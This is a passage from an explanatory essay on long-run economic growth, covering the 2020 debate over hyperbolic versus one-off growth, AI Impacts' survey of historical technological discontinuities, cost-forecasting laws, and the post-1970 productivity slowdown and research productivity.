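Galor's theory fits the broad timing in England. Crafts and Mills note that it predicts very slow growth in output per person late in the Malthusian period, and England's modest growth before the factories matches this. The evidence that schooling set off the Industrial Revolution is weaker. When Crafts accounted for workers' years of schooling, his estimate of productivity growth in the early nineteenth century barely changed. Education may better explain why growth continued than why it began, although years of schooling would miss skills that people learned in workshops.

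Galor and Weil also show that a step can occur without a change in the underlying rules. In their model, the same equations hold before and after the takeoff, which occurs once slow accumulation carries the economy past a threshold. But the takeoff would be very hard to predict from earlier growth rates, because education does not affect growth until the threshold is near.

### The dispute of 2020

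Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* set off a long debate about whether the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. Garfinkel argued that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long-standing hyperbolic trend. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Roodman were among those who replied.

Garfinkel agreed that growth had sped up enormously, but not that it had been speeding up all along. If an economy did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, the scale effect B in the growth equation from the first section, fitted to all of that economy's history, would be clearly above zero, even though growth changed only once and never depended on the economy's size. A positive B estimated from a period that includes the Industrial Revolution is therefore poor evidence for hyperbolic growth.

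So he looked at earlier population figures on their own. Starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later observations one by one, he found that B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With the figures up to 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave more weight to longer intervals, B became significantly positive for most of the period, but largely because of the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when people were starting to farm. He put little trust in any of these results because he regarded many of the population figures as little better than guesses.

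He leaned towards a one-off transition mainly for other reasons. Most economic historians he had read, including Mokyr, describe the Industrial Revolution as a real change in how economies grow. It also began in a small part of the world, and a theory based on population would not predict that it would start in Britain. Countries of similar size can also grow at very different rates for decades. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history, so institutions can hold growth back for a long time, and growth can surge when those institutions change.

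Christiano accepted that the ancient figures were too poor to show acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE. He thought the question should therefore be judged roughly as it would be without them, and he had two reasons to prefer a continuous process.

One reason to prefer a hyperbola was its simplicity. It needs three constants, while Hanson's preferred model needs eight: a size and growth rate for each of three modes, plus two to control the transitions. A model with more adjustable constants can fit almost any rising curve more closely, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the model is right. Before looking at the data, we should also give any exact combination of eight constants a lower probability than an exact combination of three.

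The data get better after 1500, and they show growth rising over several centuries. If growth had jumped from a steady farming rate to a steady industrial one, it should have stayed low until the jump. Christiano thought three exponentials fitted that period terribly. Hanson had run into the same problem and needed either a fourth mode or a very slow transition.

Garfinkel replied that a real transition could take centuries and need not look like two exponentials added together. He attributed part of the rapid population growth after 1500 to a one-time event, the arrival in Europe of maize and potatoes from the Americas. He also listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy sources, institutions and the use of organised research. Christiano answered that more differences make a sudden change harder to explain, because so many things would have had to change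 together. Garfinkel thought they had, even if nobody could fully say why.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel often tested whether B equals one, as in Kremer's simple model, instead of whether it is above zero, which is the question that matters. Garfinkel accepted this. His interval for B of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out Kremer's value but only just excludes Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so his regression is a much stronger argument against Kremer than against Roodman.

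Roodman also wanted defenders of the step view to state what evidence would count against it. If a model doesn't specify how its errors should behave, almost any curve can be said to fit, because any mismatch can be attributed to error. And he knew of no simple theory that would generate one growth mode after another. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that every later revolution already existed at the beginning but was too small to notice.

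He nevertheless conceded that acceleration might come in episodes. The world economy in 1820 was unexpectedly large by the standard of his own equation, and he thought it possible that all the episodes were already over. But he did not think growth in steps was necessarily less likely to reach infinity than growth along a curve. If a mode with a two-week doubling time lasted for nine doublings, it would end after about four months. A further speed-up by a factor of 150 would reduce the doubling time to about two hours, and the mode after that would last only minutes.

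### What the record can decide

The evidence counts against a sudden jump around 1800, as Christiano argues. The English productivity estimates, the lower growth figures for 1760 to 1830 and the rise of world population after 1500 all suggest a change that took at least two centuries. But as Garfinkel argues, this doesn't establish a trend going back to the start of farming. An economy can take two centuries to move from one growth rate to another, as in the two-sector example, without having accelerated beforehand.

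A change over two centuries is gradual compared with a human life but fast compared with the 860 years that output took to double in Hanson's farming mode. Christiano expected random variation to shift the date of a takeoff by about one doubling time, or several centuries. With variation that large, both England's slow start and Britain's lead over China could be noise around a hyperbola.

Better data on the years between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE would help most, but population may be a poor guide to technological progress even if we could count it accurately. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income in England raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. They estimate that after a plague, the population would have needed 116 to 354 years to recover half its loss, depending on how they treated changes in working days. If other populations responded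 as slowly, technological progress could have sped up a century or more before the change was visible in population figures.

The choice between a step and a curve matters most for forecasting growth. On the curve, with B at 0.55, every doubling of world output should raise its growth rate by about 46%, so an economy growing by 3% a year should be growing by 4.4% after it has doubled. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off step, we cannot infer from it whether growth will stay at 3%, fall as the best opportunities run out, or speed up for some new reason.

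If growth has already jumped twice, with farming and with industry, it is not strange to expect another jump. Garfinkel thought this reasoning alone would put the odds of at least one more above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. But two cases give almost no information about when it would come, and they could easily have had different causes. Christiano's conclusion was similarly modest. He thought the whole record justified answering "maybe, maybe not" when asked whether growth will accelerate further, and so giving up the common assumption that the future will resemble the last few decades.

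Forecasters who expect a curve can look for acceleration in total output, but those who expect steps have to look at small parts of the economy, because a new sector's growth takes so long to show up in the total. In the two-sector example, the new sector grew twenty times as fast as the old one from the beginning, but total output was still growing by only 0.22% a year a century later.

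## Sudden jumps in single technologies

Sudden jumps should be easier to see in data on single technologies than in estimates of total output. If a technology improves smoothly, each new record should beat the last by about the expected amount, but some have beaten the previous record by far more.

The research group AI Impacts searched history for such jumps to learn how likely abrupt progress in AI is. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports what the group found in 37 technological trends.

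### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measured the size of each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

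Ten events produced what Grace calls large and robust jumps, meaning jumps of more than a century that the researchers judged to be clear departures from an established trend. Another five produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to support a confident prediction. On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years of data, and these jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress.

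About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but the trends were not chosen at random. The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some of which they got by offering a reward or searching the internet for abrupt graphs. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies and thought 12 had made big jumps. He guessed that closer study would confirm a third of those as large and robust, or 8% of all 50, and suspected that even this was too high.

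The results depend on many judgments, such as where a trend begins and whether to treat it as linear or exponential. Grace expects some details to be wrong but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten large jumps.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in slow-moving technologies. Doubling a record is a jump of 70 years if the record had been growing by 1% a year, but only two years if it had been growing by 40%, roughly the pace of computer chips. A chip would have to be about 400 trillion times better than its predecessor to be a century ahead. The absence of century-long jumps in fast-moving fields is therefore weak evidence that progress there is smooth.

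### A pyramid, a ship, a plane and a bomb

In the data Grace uses, the height of the world's tallest structures rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years. Then, around 2650 BCE, Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres tall. That gain would have taken about 43,000 years at the earlier rate in metres per year, or about 11,500 years at the earlier percentage rate. The 13-metre figure may leave out a temple on top of the structure, but if the true height was double that, the gain would still equal about 3,700 years of growth at the resulting percentage rate.

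Within about a century, four more pyramids broke the height record, the last at 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nothing was more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. A forecast extrapolated from the century of pyramid building would have been as misleading as one based on the seven thousand years before it.

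The steamship *Great Eastern*, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of those warships. But the warships had been growing at an increasing rate, close to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

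AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* notes that a hyperbola also removes every jump of more than ten years from the warship data. It therefore describes the past better than an exponential, but the small figure for the *Great Eastern* is partly an artefact. The curve reaches infinity only about that many years after the ship, so no ship of any size could have been further ahead of the trend. The hyperbola then failed, as the population forecast of 1960 did. By many measures, shipbuilders took forty years to build anything larger than the *Great Eastern*.

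The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, by John Alcock and Arthur Brown in 1919, raised the speed of the crossing by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Alcock and Brown crossed in around 16 hours, flying about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of a record-breaking liner a few years later. Planes needed to get only 8 or 9% faster each year to reach Alcock and Brown's speed by 1919. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. The Atlantic record jumped because it did not reflect sixteen years of gains in speed until a plane had that range.

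Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per unit of weight. Over about a thousand years, chemists and gunpowder makers had raised this from half to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, pound for pound. At the earlier percentage rate, this gain would have taken about 5,600 years. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because nuclear weapons were so expensive.

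### Which jumps could anyone have foreseen?

Jumps caused by a threshold are the easiest to foresee. In 1910, someone plotting the range and speed of planes could have predicted that the first planes able to cross the ocean would be much faster than ships. Similarly, a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first intercontinental missile had to be far faster than any plane. Missiles cut the shortest time for an attack between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks an observer could have forecast this jump by following the speed of rockets.

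The date a technology crosses a threshold can still depend on a few people. Telegraphs already worked on land when the first Atlantic cable opened in 1858, but the cable failed after about a month. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a cable and kept raising money until a lasting one was completed in 1866. The size of the jump in speed also depended on the length of the message. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

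New physical effects are much harder to predict from past performance. Nothing in the history of chemical explosives pointed to nuclear fission, though physicists who knew about fission could see the possibility a few years ahead. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, surprised even specialists. Physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 they found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, and a year later a related material worked above 90 kelvin. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

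Concentrated spending can produce a sudden jump in a technology when the advance is already possible. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, surely far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The pyramids also required a ruler willing to devote huge resources to one purpose. A forecaster could have anticipated these jumps only by knowing about the plans, and the Manhattan Project was secret.

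Some jumps came from projects that hardly anyone needed. Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to make the trip. Its owners ran the ship at a loss for years, then sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables, including the successful one of 1866. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with an earlier record of about one mile. It was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but the army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if anyone had wanted one. In cases like these, the jump came when someone became willing to pay for it, which forecasters cannot predict from earlier records.

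Jumps are most common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This may be because one eccentric builder can set a size record, while the cost or output of a whole industry depends on thousands of people. Many important inventions produced no clear jump at all. American deaths from syphilis, for example, were already falling quickly before penicillin, which caused no clear jump in that trend.

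A jump may also be the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Progress in superconductors was faster for a few years after a jump, but in the case of the pyramids the faster progress soon stopped.

### Regular declines in cost

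Costs follow much steadier trends. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen date and comparing its forecast with what happened later.

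Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever produced doubles, made the best forecasts. The general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. The two laws give the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it did for most of these technologies. If that total doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that forecasts from both laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their success therefore does not establish whether extra production makes a technology cheaper or costs would have fallen anyway.

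Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, added random shocks to Moore's law:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. A shortage that raises costs this year also raises the starting point for next year, so shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out at once. If someone forecasts τ years ahead from m yearly changes in cost, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is roughly

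K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging μ, a mistake that is repeated in every year of the forecast. For a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the two terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from a misjudged trend. With 33 yearly changes, the second term falls to 12.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, with K at 0.15. The forecasts in the table start from that date and are based on 33 years of data. The real price should be within the error factor of the forecast about 95% of the time, so a factor of 3 means the price should be between a third of the forecast and three times the forecast.

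| Years ahead | Forecast price per watt | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | $0.50 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | $0.30 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 20 | $0.11 | 5.5 | 10 |

The last column allows part of each shock to carry over into the next year's change. Farmer and Lafond added this because squared errors in their hindcasts were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. With this addition, their formula matched how errors grew over horizons of up to 20 years in more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies.

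The result is impressive, but the test was somewhat generous. The study chose the strength of the carry-over to match the errors it was trying to explain, and a direct estimate from the cost data was much lower. It also dropped 13 of its original 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster looking at a young technology does not know whether its costs will clearly fall. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons.

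### Later tests

The formula can now be tested against ten years of solar prices that came after it was fitted. Its forecast for 2023 is $0.30 per watt, in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical price that year at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was close, but its 95% range, from $0.07 to $1.29, was so wide that the price could hardly have fallen outside it.

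Baumgärtner and Farmer also show how a total cost can depart from its trend even when its parts do not. They assembled solar costs for 65 countries and wind costs for 68. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install.

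Suppose a turbine and its installation each cost $100, and only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year. The total falls by 2% in the first year but by only about 0.5% a year after half a century. For this reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, and solar power to reach about $8 by 2050, or $12 to $15 under Wright's law. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so production growth has to slow, and the two laws' forecasts will then diverge.

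Performance seems to improve more unevenly than cost, even in electronics. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records to track the best electronic components on sale. Across 29 measures of performance, 78% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance of at least 26%, the first year supplied an average of 79% of the total gain, compared with the third expected from perfectly steady progress. However, choosing periods that start with a large advance guarantees that the first year will look unusually good.

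On the typical measure, only about 1.5% of products were at least three-quarters as good as the leading ones. The best products can therefore improve suddenly while the products people buy change slowly. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict advances in 204 measures, but their forecasts did not improve when they added information about competitors and the range of products on sale.

### How S-shaped curves add up

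Many individual technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, names the logistic and Gompertz curves as the most widely used descriptions of this S shape. The logistic curve is

performance = L / (1 + a × e^(−bt))

where L is the limit, a sets when the rise happens, and b sets how steep it is. The rise and the levelling off are symmetrical.

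According to *The real cost of sequencing*, the decades of exponential progress in computer hardware were the sum of many S-curves, with new techniques taking off as older ones approached their limits. The chip industry also used Moore's law to plan its research, which may have helped keep progress on schedule.

Suppose each new technology can add twice as much as the one before and reaches the midpoint of its rise ten years later. Each takes about 11 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its limit. In the table, technologies A, B and C have limits of 10, 20 and 40.

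| Year | Older | A | B | C | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 43 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 61 |

Every technology eventually stops improving, but their total grows by about 40% every five years and stays within about 2% of an exponential curve. The Atlantic speed record did not follow this pattern because it depended only on the fastest vehicle, not on the sum of all vehicles' contributions. Planes therefore had no effect on the record until they became faster than ships.

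The total grows smoothly only as long as new technologies keep arriving on time. If nobody invents C or anything after it, the total in year 10 is 30 instead of 31, a difference a forecaster would probably attribute to noise. Growth then fades, and the total never gets past 40.

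## The productivity slowdown since the 1970s and theories of stagnation

Rich countries have multiplied their research effort since the Second World War. If each researcher had kept adding as much to growth as before, productivity would have grown faster and faster. Instead, productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s and, apart from about a decade around 2000, stayed slow until at least 2019. Good annual statistics cover the whole period, so this slowdown is much better established than any in ancient history, but economists still disagree about its cause.

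### How large the slowdown is

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated American growth in total factor productivity (TFP) back to 1890. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official figures for private nonfarm businesses in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | TFP growth per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46% | Gordon |
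| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | Gordon |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | Gordon |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | BLS |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | BLS |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | BLS |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | BLS |

Productivity would take 37 years to double at its 1920 to 1970 growth rate and more than a century at its 2007 to 2019 rate.

As with world output, whether productivity growth after 1970 looks like a slump depends on the years we compare it with. It has mostly matched or beaten the rate of 1890 to 1920, so the half-century in between could equally be the anomaly. Income per person in the United States has stayed close to its long-run trend. Roodman notes that it has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and by Gordon's figures, output per person grew by 1.77% a year from 1970 to 2014. Americans partly made up for slower productivity growth by working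 more hours per person, mainly because more women took paid jobs.

Growth has picked up since 2019, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on 2021. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, puts TFP growth at 3.9% that year, when businesses were reopening after the pandemic, and at −1.1% in 2022. The average from 2022 to 2025 was only 0.7%.

Labour productivity (output per hour worked), which also rises when workers get more equipment, has done better. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is a preliminary figure for a single quarter, expressed as an annual rate. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* (2026) gives the steadier comparison with a year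 earlier.

Revisions account for part of this speed-up. Early in the year, BLS (2026) raised its growth rate for the period since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had estimated. The Polish financial newspaper Parkiet reports further upward revisions, to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). A difference of 0.7 percentage points between two periods is therefore noticeable, but too small and too recent to establish a new trend.

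### Inventions that could come only once

Gordon thinks the fast growth was the exception. In the late nineteenth century, inventors developed electric power, the internal combustion engine, modern chemistry and the telephone, and cities began to install running water and sewers. These changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. In 1885, a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying water, a chore that piped water later eliminated. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, but airliners have hardly become faster since 1958.

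The gains lasted until about 1970 because it took that long to extend the inventions to most homes and workplaces. Computers then transformed communication and entertainment, but they did less for food, housing and transport. Gordon also expected an ageing population and slower gains in education to hold growth back. He forecast that labour productivity in the whole economy would rise by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. So far his forecast looks too pessimistic, although the 2.2% recorded since 2019 covers only businesses outside farming, where productivity usually grows a little faster than in the whole economy.

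His history explains well why the boom ended, but it is weaker as a forecast because we can recognise a great invention only by what people later do with it. Someone listing the great inventions in 1870 would have included steam engines and railways, and could have concluded that the best was over just before the fastest century of progress on record.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth with the research behind it:

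research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The number of effective researchers here is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries do not count as more research. If growth stays at 2% while the number of researchers rises from 1,000 to 10,000, research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is computer chips. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity in the industry has fallen by a factor of about 18.

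Research on corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields rose by only about 1 to 2% a year throughout. New drug approvals in the United States per unit of research fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from cancer with the number of published clinical trials. The ratio fell from more than eight years saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

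For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. These totals could be misleading on their own, because an economy with twice as many researchers may also make twice as many kinds of product, leaving the research effort per product unchanged. The studies of chips, crops and drugs avoid this problem by following the same product over time.

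### Why steady growth needs more and more research

Economists usually describe the falling returns with this equation:

growth rate of A = θ × S / A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas, measured by the level of technology, S is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. If β is zero and S is population, the equation reduces to Kremer's assumption that each person adds a constant percentage to technology.

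Growth stays constant only if S rises as fast as A^β. When A grows by 1% a year, A^β grows by about β%. Hence

required growth of research effort = β × growth rate of technology

For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1. If technology grows by 1.5% a year, it doubles in about 46 years. If β is 3, another 1% improvement by then takes 2³, or eight, times as much research. Technology can therefore keep growing at 1.5% only if the number of researchers grows by about 4.5% a year.

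| Research effort | Growth now | After 50 years | After 100 years | Technology after 100 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 4.5% a year | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| Grows by 1.5% a year | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.3 |
| Stays constant | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.6 |

If research effort keeps growing by 1.5% a year, productivity growth eventually settles at a third of that rate, or 0.5%. So the number of researchers can rise every year while productivity growth falls, which is roughly what happened after 1970.

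The number of researchers has grown faster than the population for decades because countries moved a rising share of their workers into research and kept young people in school for longer. This cannot continue indefinitely, since the share of workers in research cannot exceed 100%. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the research productivity estimates, calculated in 2002 that these two changes accounted for about 80% of recent American growth. Roodman finds it puzzling that American income per person has kept growing at about the same pace even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The rising share of researchers may have made up for the slower population growth.

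Ideas can also get harder to find while growth speeds up. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post on an online progress forum, argues that growth depends on the balance between how hard ideas are to find and how good people are at finding them. It claims that over the long run, people have usually become better at finding ideas faster than ideas have become harder to find, which makes the recent slowdown the exception. In Roodman's model, output can also accelerate even while the returns to research fall.

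In the Malthusian economy of earlier sections, with α at two-thirds, doubling technology eventually multiplies the population by eight. That is exactly enough to offset a β of 3, so growth would speed up with any smaller β. The fertility decline ended this supply of extra researchers.

### If the population shrinks

Jones applied the same equations to a shrinking population in *The End of Economic Growth? Unintended Consequences of a Declining Population* (2022). Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, and the United Nations expects world population to start falling late this century.

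If research effort shrinks by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to only a hundred years of research at today's level. Because that total is finite, growth in technology eventually ends. In the example above, technology would level off at about 1.8 times its present level. Even if ideas did not get any harder to find, it would level off at about 4.5 times. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero. He also finds that once the population has fallen far enough, policies that would have made it grow again may no longer be worth adopting.

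The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but the result depends on fertility staying below replacement for centuries. A rising share of researchers, or machines that do research, could postpone stagnation for a long time. On the other hand, Jones assumes that people never lose knowledge. If a small population forgets difficult techniques, as Henrich argued happened in Tasmania, technology could decline instead of levelling off.

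Since 2023, Hanson has used this reasoning on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, to forecast that a falling population will shrink the world economy and that innovation will nearly stop for a long time, perhaps centuries, unless machines take over most human work first. The pause would end once groups that still have large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, had grown enough to restore the world's population. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their number has been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, they would pass eight billion in a little under three centuries.

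This forecast seems odd beside Hanson's earlier one of an economy that doubles every few weeks, but the two are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the new growth mode or the population decline comes first. When the pause would end is much less certain than the decline itself. The Amish might run short of farmland, have smaller families or lose more of their children to the surrounding society. They are also wary of new technology, so they might not start inventing it even if there were billions of them.

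### Harder to find or harder to use?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* treats constant percentage growth as the standard, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, questions that choice. When a farmer's yield rises by two bushels an acre every year, its percentage growth falls. If research productivity meant units of technology per researcher instead of percentage growth per researcher, it would have risen for chips instead of falling. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a gain of roughly two million times, so each researcher added over 100,000 times as many transistors at the end of that period as at the start. For the whole economy, research productivity would still have fallen, but by a factor of about 14 instead of 41, because TFP has risen roughly threefold since the 1930s.

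*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods, criticizes the equation itself. The general version replaces S with S^λ, where λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. If λ is 0, extra researchers contribute nothing, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work or because research spending does not drive TFP. According to the survey, Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, and nothing in their paper or data supports this. Someone who rejects the assumption can reasonably reject their conclusion too.

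The exact value of λ matters little as long as it is well above zero. On the figures for the whole economy, if λ is one, research has to grow about 3.1 times as fast as technology to sustain growth. If λ is one half, β falls to about 1.8 and research has to grow about 3.6 times as fast. The result changes completely only when λ is close to zero, and it is hard to believe that nearly all the extra chip designers since 1971 were useless. But that is an argument from common sense, and *Estimating Idea Production* points out that anyone who accepts the equation needs reasons from outside the data.

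Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They separated two steps that the older work had combined, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Using patents as a measure of ideas, they tracked every patenting firm in the United States over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research have increased. Firms that patent more still raise their labour productivity faster, and this link has been fairly steady. But the growth not accounted for by patents has declined.

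If a patent still represents as much of an idea as it did 45 years ago, the productivity slowdown must have started outside research. That assumption is very uncertain, because companies also take out patents to block competitors or bargain with them, so the number of patents could grow without any increase in useful ideas. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence against this, though it may partly reflect well-run firms being both more productive and more likely to patent.

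*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. In a healthy market, a firm with a better product takes customers and workers from its rivals. If this now happens more slowly, the same invention raises average productivity less. This explanation would fit what Fort and colleagues found, but a decline in growth that patents do not explain could have many other causes.

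Researchers also disagree about how to measure research productivity. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures in the literature and notes that they do not move together. Patents per dollar can rise while growth per researcher falls, so both sides can be right about the measure they use. Growth per researcher is the more useful of the two for forecasting output, whatever caused it to fall.

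### Are discoveries less disruptive?

Science might also have become more cautious. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a disruptive paper makes the work before it unnecessary, so later scientists cite the new paper without citing its sources. Their index looks at citations in the five years after publication:

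disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but not its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite the sources but not the paper. If the numbers are 30, 10 and 60, the paper scores 0.2. Scores range from −1 to 1. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. For patents, it fell by about 79 to 92% between 1980 and 2010.

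In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues traced much of this decline to errors in the data. When a database lists no sources for a paper, no later paper can be recorded as citing them, so b and c are both zero and the paper scores 1, the maximum. Holst and colleagues found that the database had missed the references of many such papers, and that these errors are more common for older papers.

A few faulty records can have a large effect. Suppose that ordinary papers score 0.05 on average in every year, and that papers with no recorded sources score 1. If 10% of the papers from an early year have no recorded sources, the average for that year is 0.145. If only 1% of later papers have this fault, the average drops to about 0.06. Better records alone would make disruption appear to fall by almost 60%.

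Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even in their critics' data and statistical model. They compare its size to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize. Both sides can be right if errors greatly exaggerated a real decline.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its five authors, so it is not an independent assessment. They found the studies mainly by searching for works that cite four papers on the disruption index, including their own, and at least twenty of the studies use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. The list therefore represents far fewer than 105 separate tests.

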